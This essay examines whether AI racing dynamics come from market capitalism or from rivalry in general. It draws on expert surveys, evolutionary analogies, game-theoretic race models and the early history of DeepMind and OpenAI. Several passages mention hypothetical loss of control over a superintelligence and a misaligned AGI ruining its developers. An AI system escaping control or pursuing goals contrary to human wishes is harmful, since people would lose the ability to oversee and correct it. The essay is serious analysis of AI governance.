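# Is the AI race a product of market capitalism, or would any political economy produce one?

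## What the question asks and what could answer it

Racing dynamics occur when a developer moves faster, or takes less care, than it would if no rival might finish first. People now use the term mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies building these models often say that competition makes them move faster and take more risks than they would alone. Several hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and many researchers worry about what happens if someone builds it in a hurry.

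Some people blame the AI race on market capitalism, in which private firms answer to investors and compete for profit. Others think that independent powers who want the same technology will race for it under any political economy, meaning the way a society decides who owns, funds and directs production and research. If profit is the cause, public ownership or tighter control of companies could remove the pressure to race, but if the cause is rivalry, nationalising the laboratories would only change who is racing, and the rivals would have to agree to stop.

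In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The panel put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if organisations carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, the estimate was no longer above 10%, so the panel apparently thought the problem at least partly tractable. These figures are averages of opinion, and the definition the experts worked from covered both companies and "state-like actors", so the ratings don't show which of the two is the source.

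### Speed, safety and spending

The word "race" covers at least three kinds of behaviour: speeding up, cutting safety, and matching a rival's spending. They often go together, and researchers often combine them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, players choose between safe and unsafe development, and extra speed comes with extra risk. But a real developer can speed up without becoming less careful, by hiring more people or dropping side projects.

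*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes cutting safety as a race to the bottom. One company trims its testing to gain time, and the others follow so as not to fall behind. All of them end up with less safety than they wanted, while their relative positions hardly change. Some of the pressure is specific to markets, since listed companies have to show investors progress every quarter. But competition does not always make developers careless, because legal liability, coordination between rivals and the advantages of a reliable product can all encourage caution, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

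Spending is a poor guide to whether rivals are racing. Matching a rival's spending counts as racing only if the money helps a competitor reach the goal sooner. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the United States and China are not in a spending race, because AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget. Scharre sees a contest over which military can adopt the technology better. The 1% figure excludes private companies' spending, so it has little bearing on the commercial race, but it shows that two powers can be serious rivals without driving up each other's budgets.

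A developer with no competitors may still hurry because it wants the benefits soon or because its leaders are impatient, so haste alone is not racing. Whether a developer is racing depends on whether it would have behaved differently without rivals, which nobody observes directly.

### Contingent or convergent

The dispute over whether capitalism causes the AI race resembles an older one in biology about which features of life were bound to appear. An outcome is contingent if it depends on particular institutions, people or events, and so could easily have been different. It is convergent if similar pressures lead to it from many different starting points.

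The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the contrast famous in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago, and letting it play again. He thought luck had largely decided which of the period's strange animals left descendants, and that a replay would fill the world with different creatures, almost certainly without humans. Simon Conway Morris, whose work on the fossils Gould had relied on, disagreed. According to Nautilus' *If the World Began Again, Would Life as We Know It Exist?*, Conway Morris thinks that the Earth offers a finite number of niches and that natural selection keeps filling them in the same few ways. In his view, dolphins or crows might have evolved large brains if apes had not.

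Part of this quarrel was about the level of detail. Mike Foote, in *Contingency and Convergence* (1998), a review of Conway Morris's reply to Gould, suggested that a particular venomous snail may depend on a string of accidents, while a sea-floor predator of some kind is close to inevitable. The same distinction applies to races. The question is about the general pattern of rivals hurrying each other towards a powerful technology, since nobody thinks that history had to produce OpenAI, or chatbots in the 2020s. Foote also proposed a rough measure, which compares how long conditions have favoured a feature with how long the feature has existed. A long lag suggests contingency. For races, one could ask how soon rivals begin to hurry once a technology comes within reach of more than one of them.

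Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, add that an outcome is contingent or robust only relative to a starting point. Eyes might be near certain once complex animals exist, even if complex animals are a fluke. Claims about racing also differ in what they take as given, and three of them are worth keeping apart:

- **The market claim:** only market economies produce such races.
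- **The rivalry claim:** any set of independent rivals does, whether they are companies, ministries or states.
- **The civilization claim:** any civilization that can develop the technology will race for it.

Each claim requires fewer conditions than the one before. A clear race between developers with no stake in a market would refute the market claim. The rivalry claim would be weaker if several independent powers wanted a technology, could build it and knew about each other, but still didn't hurry. The civilization claim is odder, because a race requires rivals by definition. A world under one government could not race unless its own agencies, laboratories or scientists competed. So the claim is really that civilizations always contain rivals or eventually meet them.

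### Lovely, Chalmers and Schneier

Few people defend the market claim in its pure form, though the journalist Garrison Lovely comes fairly close. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely's book *Obsolete* treats the AI race as a problem of political economy. In an earlier cover story for the same socialist magazine, Lovely summed up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". Readers objected that the Soviet Union had built dangerous technologies without capitalism, and that China's government wants AI for security and national strength.

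Lovely argued that firms will pursue AGI far more aggressively than governments would. A firm maximises profit, and AGI could bring enormous profit by replacing paid labour. A government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and popular support, which AGI might damage. A firm can also leave the rest of society to bear the risk of a disaster, whereas a government has more reason to pay for preventing one. Lovely thought it significant that the leading laboratories are all corporations. But Lovely also said that the article described the world as it is, and made few claims about what another system would do. Lovely also reported a concession to the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers had said in an interview that socialist societies would feel strong pressure to build AGI too.

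Chalmers's remark is compatible with most of what Lovely believes. A society can want AGI badly and still build it slowly if nobody else is close. One economic argument supports Lovely on the difference in degree. AI progress depends on buying huge numbers of computers, and private owners who expect to keep the returns have a reason to buy them. Planners could in principle spend a fifth of national income on computers, but they would gain little personally. That explains why markets might reach AGI sooner, but not why a planned economy with a rival would be more careful. Lovely's point that governments bear the consequences of disasters is also weaker if a government fears defeat more than an accident.

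In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's line that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or it could let managers give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. Schneier thinks these incentives drive the pace of development in much the same way, and that companies keep retraining their models at the largest possible scale because the market rewards it, not because anything about AI requires it.

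Schneier gives two examples of other paths. Chinese developers, under a different system, release smaller and cheaper models for anyone to use. In Switzerland, universities and other public institutions built a model called Apertus with public computers and licensed data. Both examples show that political economy shapes what developers build, but they are weaker evidence about whether it makes them race. By Schneier's account, China is betting that lean models will win it wide use and perhaps national influence, which sounds like a competitor choosing a different strategy. Apertus is not a contender for the frontier, so it isn't evidence of how a public laboratory would behave if it were.

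### Competition as a selecting force

The best-developed case for the rivalry claim comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In 2015 Dafoe proposed a mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, to explain how technology can seem to drive history even though people make all the decisions. Most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain wealth or military strength. That group's neighbours then have to adopt the technology too or lose resources to the group that did. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe responded to the old saying that technology merely opens a door: "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

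Dafoe, following the historian Thomas Hughes, uses the British electricity supply as an example. Britain long kept small local power stations, which suited its taste for local control and which it could afford. It abandoned this arrangement without being conquered, after the First World War exposed how expensive the local stations were. Parliament decided on a national grid in 1926.

Selection of this kind rarely has to run its course, because people foresee what would happen if they fell behind and act first. This foresight makes the mechanism far more powerful, but also much harder to verify. If leaders hurry because they expect to lose otherwise, an observer could just as well say that an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness is driving them. Dafoe concedes this difficulty. It is serious for the argument about AI, because a company that cites competitive pressure may be responding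 to a real threat, thinking out of habit or making an excuse.

Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Suppose a government funds AGI research because it fears attack by a better-armed neighbour. The neighbour cannot be sure that the purpose is defensive, so it starts its own programme, which gives the first government more to fear. This can happen even if neither government seeks conquest or profit. Officials in that position might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if the alternative was to lag behind, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A government can sometimes halt a race to the bottom among its own companies by regulating them, but no comparable authority exists above states, so taking AI out of private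 hands could make the race harder to stop.

Constructivists, the historians and sociologists who study how people shape particular technologies, object to this whole account. Up close, the development of the bicycle or the aeroplane was full of competing visions and dead ends, and nothing fixed the result in advance. Critics in this tradition say that calling AGI inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else. Dotson (2015), who studied how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, says it is well recognised that determinism tends to be antidemocratic. Dafoe replies that reformers who are naive about what they can change will waste their effort where the system resists change.

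Much of this disagreement is about scale. Dafoe observes that scholars who study individual decisions tend to see outcomes as chosen, while those who study centuries tend to see them as necessary, and that both can be right. For example, wars are rare in any given year but common over a few hundred years. The important decisions in the AI race may fall within a decade or two, which is short enough for a handful of people to matter a great deal, whereas Dafoe's mechanism is strongest over much longer periods.

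### What the cases can test

Biologists can sometimes rerun evolution from an earlier point. Richard Lenski split one population of bacteria into twelve flasks in 1988 and froze samples every few months. After about 31,500 generations, a single population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in its flask. Nautilus reports that Lenski's student Zachary Blount then thawed 72 earlier samples from that population and let them evolve again. Only four evolved the ability again, all of them frozen after generation 30,500, so the ability depended on earlier mutations that the other populations lacked.

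No experiment can settle this question, so the evidence has to come from twentieth-century cases. These include commercial laboratories, wartime and Cold War weapons programmes, Soviet rocketry, state computing projects, and scientists competing for priority with neither profit nor war at stake. The most useful evidence shows when people in a programme learned what a rival was doing and whether their pace then changed. If they sped up on news of a rival and slowed down when the rival dropped out, competition was probably driving the work, whereas a steady pace suggests another cause. The historical literature is biased towards races, because they make good stories and few books are written about weapons that two countries both decided not to rush.

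A long list of races is weaker evidence if the races are not independent of one another. Powell and Mariscal discuss the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, which evolved the same set of specialised forms on one island after another. The lizards all began with very similar bodies and patterns of growth, so the repetition may reflect what they inherited and reveal little about what evolution would do elsewhere. A few convergences between very different creatures are better evidence than dozens between close relatives. By the same reasoning, five AI companies in California that share investors, staff and ideas are closer to one case than to five.

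The evidence from socialist states has a similar problem, because every one of them had capitalist rivals. If the Soviet Union raced, it may have done so because the United States was already racing. A defender of the market claim can therefore say that capitalism started the contest and the security dilemma spread it. A Soviet race would still show that a developer can race without the profit motive, but it would leave open whether a race needs at least one capitalist participant to start.

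Some evidence avoids part of this difficulty. Soviet design bureaus, the state organisations that designed weapons, rockets or aircraft, competed with one another for approval and funds. Their rivalry was internal to a planned economy, even when the weapons were meant for use against a capitalist one. Scientists also raced to publish long before Wall Street could have been the cause. The evidence is thinnest for the claim about civilization, because there has been only one human history and nearly all its parts have been in contact for the past few centuries. The nearest substitutes for a separate history are states that had few rivals for a time, such as Ming China and Tokugawa Japan, but both eventually met outsiders who had gone on competing.

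## What makes a race in theory: two models worked through

Nobody can observe how a developer would have behaved without its rivals, but in a mathematical model one can remove the rivals and work out what changes. Game theorists describe each player by the choices open to it and by its payoffs, numbers representing how much it values each outcome. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, and most models of the AI race are about equilibria of that kind.

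Two of these models are simple enough to work through by hand. In the older one, developers give up safety to get ahead, and in the newer one, they choose how fast to go.

### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

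A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's safe success than its own. When e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. The leader would like to take full precautions, but then the second team could win by taking fewer. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team has to go just below s − Δ to win. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e when the leader's AI turns out safe, which happens with probability s, and nothing otherwise. So it stays behind as long as

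s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing its place, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader sets s = 0.5 and accepts a 50% risk of disaster. The second team gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by letting the leader win and about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to try. If the leader had insisted on full safety, the second team would have got 0.4 by staying behind and 0.7 by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1 while the lead stays the same, s falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

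A team with no rivals would set s = 1, so any shortfall in safety comes from the competition. The leader gives up safety only to keep the second team from overtaking it by cutting corners. The second team's willingness to cut corners depends on how much it minds losing. The model represents this with a single number, so the result is the same whether the team minds because of pressure from investors, fear of invasion or dislike of the other team's director.

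More teams usually raise the risk of disaster. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and a larger µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. When µ and e are both 1 and everyone's capability is known, the average risk of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because the best team tends to have a smaller lead when more teams compete.

Less information can make the race safer, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If no team knows any capability, even its own, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A team that knows a rival is right behind it gives up nearly all its safety, but a team in complete ignorance can't know that a rival is close. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger if µ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats a large field. Publishing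 everyone's capability can also be safer than keeping it private if µ and enmity are both low, but complete ignorance is always safer than either. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is much less plausible for companies that now publish their models' test scores.

### Choosing how fast to go

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once, and one team wins. In September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models two rival firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate g of less than 1.

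There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard can grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). Because β is smaller than α, a firm's own progress raises its profit more than equal progress by its rival lowers it. Firms discount future profit at rate r.

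Start both firms level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, which means advancing at speed g along with the threshold, they are never in danger and each firm's profit grows at rate g(α − β). Adding up all the discounted profit gives each firm

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, which here means going at full speed, profit grows faster, at rate α − β. But the firms are now above the threshold, and the chance that they are still in business shrinks over time. A constant hazard λ has the same effect as extra discounting, so each firm gets

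R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when P ≥ R, or equivalently when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth the two firms give up by pacing. When the hazard changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

With α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Pacing is worth 1/0.2 = 5 times its starting profit to each firm. At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times starting profit, so the firms do better by racing. At a hazard of 0.2, racing is worth only 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times, so they do better by pacing.

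This calculation compares two joint choices, but neither firm can bring about joint pacing alone. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 and one firm will race regardless. If the other is level with it and slows down, nobody is safer, because the racing firm is now in front. Even a firm with a small lead, which does control the danger for a while, would give up profit growth of (1 − g)α = 0.25 to avoid a hazard of 0.2. A firm loses less when both slow down, because it is spared some of the harm from its rival's progress. So if each firm expects the other to race, both race, and each gets 3.3 when it could have had 5.

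This leaves three regions, which the example numbers illustrate:

| Effective hazard | Each firm's payoff if both pace | Each firm's payoff if both race | Which of the two can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (below 0.1) | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.2 (between 0.1 and 0.25) | 5 | 3.3 | Either |
| 0.3 (above 0.25) | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing |

In general, the lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α. At a hazard of 0.05, the two firms would choose full speed even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace, so distrust isn't what makes them hurry. The middle region, where each firm would slow down if it could count on the other to do the same, fits AI developers' usual complaint much better. That region has width (1 − g)β, which shrinks to zero as β does, so firms get stuck in a race that neither wants only if one firm's progress hurts the other.

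Faster safety research makes AI safer and restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.04 and 0.1, and a hazard of 0.2 is enough to rule out permanent racing, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for the threshold. But pacing also depends on where the firms start. If safety is already far behind, the leader races forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

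Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm builds a model and when its rival can see it. A firm that breaks away from pacing can use the lag to build a lead before the rival responds. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and rates measured per year, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 4.6 years for a hazard of 0.2 and about eight months for a hazard of 0.12. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

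Information is dangerous in the 2013 model and helpful in this one mainly because teams in the earlier model cannot respond to one another. A leader has reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, and reason to slow down if it sees the rival slow down while it can still do the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a companion model in which stopping is permanent, finds that firms always stop by a definite point if each sees immediately when the other stops. If detection is too slow, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But when firms doubt each other's rationality, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once.

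### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who consider an AI race unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so players have no reason to keep a promise to cooperate unless someone can enforce it. In a trust dilemma, a player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and each player needs to be confident enough that the other will cooperate.

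*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a contest between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be a trust dilemma. In its illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But if racing alone were worth more than 10, say 12, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

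Katzke and Futerman think racing to build superintelligence would be bad, even on the racers' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres before the project finished. A jump in capability big enough to overwhelm another great power would also be very hard to control. And even if people could control the system, the few in command of it could dominate their own country.

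This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts the premise, but the dangers can restrain a government only if it believes in them and trusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman give an example where that trust is missing. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard both outcomes as equally catastrophic, they will build it. Inspections could lower the 20%, and they wouldn't need to be perfect, because the benefit of mutual restraint is so large.

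Other models treat the two dilemmas as different ranges of the same payoffs. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the risk they perceive. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a similar pattern. If each player must either always develop safely or always develop unsafely, only unsafe development is stable while the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%. Both are stable from there up to about 92%, and only safe development is stable above that.

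A model of a possible moratorium on superintelligence is more specific about where the boundaries lie. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause, with no risk. The result depends mainly on four things: how far one state is ahead, how uncertain the outcome is, how much winning is worth compared with losing safely, and how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose the states are level, uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale) and the contest is winner-take-all, meaning that coming first is worth far more than coming second. Their formulas then give these results:

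- **Preemption:** if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- **Trust:** between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they might both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **Safe harmony:** above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

A fourth outcome, subversion, occurs when one state is well ahead. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. When the states are level, doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

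However, the model's assumptions favor a moratorium. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe, so the only downside of pausing is a lower chance of coming first. Real governments would have to ask whether a pause would make the problem easier to solve, and what they would lose while they waited.

### When everyone shares the ruin

In most of these models, players stop racing if the possible catastrophe is large enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at the last moment before someone deploys an AGI. If the AGI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what people want, it ruins both the player who deployed it and the player who waited. The size of the ruin therefore doesn't affect the choice between leading and following.

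Suppose deployment costs 10 and the AGI has an 80% chance of working. If it works, it is worth 20 to the player who deploys first and nothing to the other. If it fails, the result is ruin, and each player loses 100. A player who deploys first can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14, while a player who waits as the other deploys can expect −20. Both figures are losses, but going first is better by 6. If ruin means a loss of 1,000 each, the figures become −194 and −200, and the gap is still 6. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With a loss of 100, it covers every AGI worth between 12.5 and 37.5, and it widens as the loss grows.

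Each player would get zero if neither deployed, which is much better than −14 or −20. Tan omits this option from the comparison, assuming that the race is already under way and that a player who waits will see its rival deploy. Roussel and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, look at an earlier choice, when holding back may lead the other side to hold back too. Fear of catastrophe can stop a player from deploying only if its rival might also hold back. Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive.

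The incentive to go first grows when each player believes that it is the more careful one. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. If ruin counts as a loss of 100, that belief makes going first more attractive by another 10, and if ruin counts as a loss of 1,000, by another 100. So the worse a player thinks disaster would be, the more reason it has to move first. This reasoning doesn't depend on a profit motive, and people in a company, a ministry or a charity could all follow it.

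### Which assumptions need a market

The results of these models depend mostly on four assumptions: several parties decide separately, coming first brings a prize, safety slows development, and some of the harm falls on others. Removing an assumption is the easiest way to see what it contributes.

In the 2013 model, a single decider takes full precautions because nobody can overtake it. With several teams, the leader also takes full precautions if enmity is zero, because no team then loses anything by coming second. In the moratorium model, both states always pause if a safe loss is worth as much as a win. If precautions didn't slow anyone down, a team could not gain by dropping them. Similarly, in the two-firm model, pacing barely slows the firms if the safety threshold moves almost as fast as they can, at least when the hazard is constant.

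Shared harm is essential to Tan's result, because if a disaster hurt only the player who caused it, each player would have a good reason to let the other go first. In the two-firm model, however, each firm counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to society.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the prize and the shared harm. The paper models three laboratories progressing from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that slows down makes a catastrophe less likely but loses time. Gan calculates how much each extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule that binds all three, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage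 points, which is the monthly discount rate. For a racing laboratory, it is 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only its own third of the hazard, and 7.5 come from the chance of taking the prize from the others. The racing laboratories reach the more advanced AI in 18 months, while under the common rule they would take 69.

The prize and the shared harm also reinforce each other. In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories use half their computing power to make models more capable. They would use 0.33% without the contest for the prize, and 3.1% if they still competed for it but counted all the harm from their own work. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves only about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

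None of the four assumptions requires a market. Gan describes the prize as commercial, but the model has no prices or demand. The "profit" in Fudenberg and Koh's model is any benefit that rises with one's own capability and falls with a rival's, and they suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Economists first studied similar contests as races between firms for patents, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who owns the contestants, so two planning ministries with the right payoffs would race just as two companies would.

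Political economy can still affect the number of racers and the enmity between them. A market may contain many laboratories, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry among more firms moves its resources from safety to speed, and that if the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Nationalising the laboratories could leave fewer racers within one country, but it might also raise enmity. An investor who owns shares in two AI companies loses little when one overtakes the other, whereas few governments would be as relaxed about being overtaken by a hostile power.

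Garrison Lovely's argument that governments have more to lose from disasters and less to gain from AGI is best read as a claim about these numbers. If Lovely is right, states would sit closer to the cautious end of each model than companies do, but the models are equally compatible with the opposite. The models do count logically against the market claim, since they show that rivals can race without a market. They don't bear on the claim that every civilization would race, because each model starts with at least two rivals.

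### Payoffs that nobody has measured

A proof shows what follows from a set of payoffs, not whether real developers have them. Nobody has measured the enmity between two AI laboratories, or how much one's progress reduces the other's profit. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of experts. Gan takes a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed from a published scenario, and sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories spend half their computing power on research. The contest therefore accounts for most of the 8.3 points largely because of how Gan set up the calculation. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the shared-harm problem is removed first. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, those shares fall to 69% and 20%.

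Models also simplify the players, usually by treating a state as one rational person. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government contains many people with contests of their own to win, including the next election. A president might race, or stop racing, to win votes even when the national interest favored the opposite.

The most doubtful assumption is that coming first brings a large prize. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, and Tan assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing. Katzke and Futerman describe a different possibility, in which AI improves gradually and spreads through many economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. States that weren't first could then keep up, and there would be much less to race for. But a government that believes second place is worthless will race just as hard if it is wrong. Applying any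 of these models to a real programme therefore requires knowing what its leaders expected to lose by finishing second.

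## Commercial AI laboratories, 2010 to 2026

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later sued the company, and the case made years of private emails public. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because Musk had filed it too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. But the emails are unusually good evidence of what the founders expected to lose by finishing second. They show at least four motives for hurrying: profit, belief in AGI, fear of a rival's values and personal ambition. Often the same person had several at once.

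### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, which few researchers then considered a respectable goal. According to the magazine profile *DeepMind and Google*, they raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did, and worried mainly that it would take too long to arrive, not that a competitor would build it first. The early investors made a 5,000% return when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, so the investment made sense both for people who believed in AGI and for people who wanted a profit.

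Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, according to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and came to dislike Hassabis.

Musk also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page. By Musk's account, Page was relaxed about the risks of AI and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Musk told the court in 2026 that OpenAI existed because of that remark, Fortune (2026) reported. As the plaintiff, Musk had an interest in telling the jury this story, but the emails from 2015 support the general point. In May that year, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would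 therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, and it was competing with DeepMind from its first day. That morning, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new recruits, and he proposed paying everyone $100,000 to $200,000 more a year. The founding team's salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day. Two months later, Musk told colleagues to spend whatever it took on talent, saying that otherwise DeepMind would beat them. Few documents show a developer responding to a rival so directly, though nothing in the exchange suggests that anyone took less care.

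Musk said he feared that Hassabis wanted "one mind to rule the world". In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this counts as very high enmity, and it has nothing to do with lost sales. Musk also put DeepMind's chance of succeeding within two or three years at more than 10%, adding that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". DeepMind did not have an AGI by 2019, so OpenAI's founders were hurrying to catch a rival that was further from the goal than they feared.

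### The charter and the cost of keeping up

By 2017 OpenAI's founders needed more computing power. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, explained to Musk that a university could once keep up with Google because researchers could use a large cluster to run more experiments but not bigger ones. Researchers had since learned to run one huge experiment across hundreds of chips, so the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. The founders started to design a for-profit company that could pay for them.

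The talks broke down over control, because Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial command of the company. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected that this could make Musk the kind of dictator they had hoped to prevent Hassabis from becoming. In the same email, they asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years influence their decisions. Musk stopped the funding and left the board in February 2018, shortly after writing that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

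Two months later, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if the project came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Such a promise is still unusual for a company. In the 2013 model, making it credibly would reduce OpenAI's enmity to zero, which lets the leader take more care.

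But the promise was hard to rely on. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and would negotiate the details case by case. In the same charter, it committed to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would give it too little influence. Two laboratories could each make this promise sincerely and still race if neither considered the other safe enough to help.

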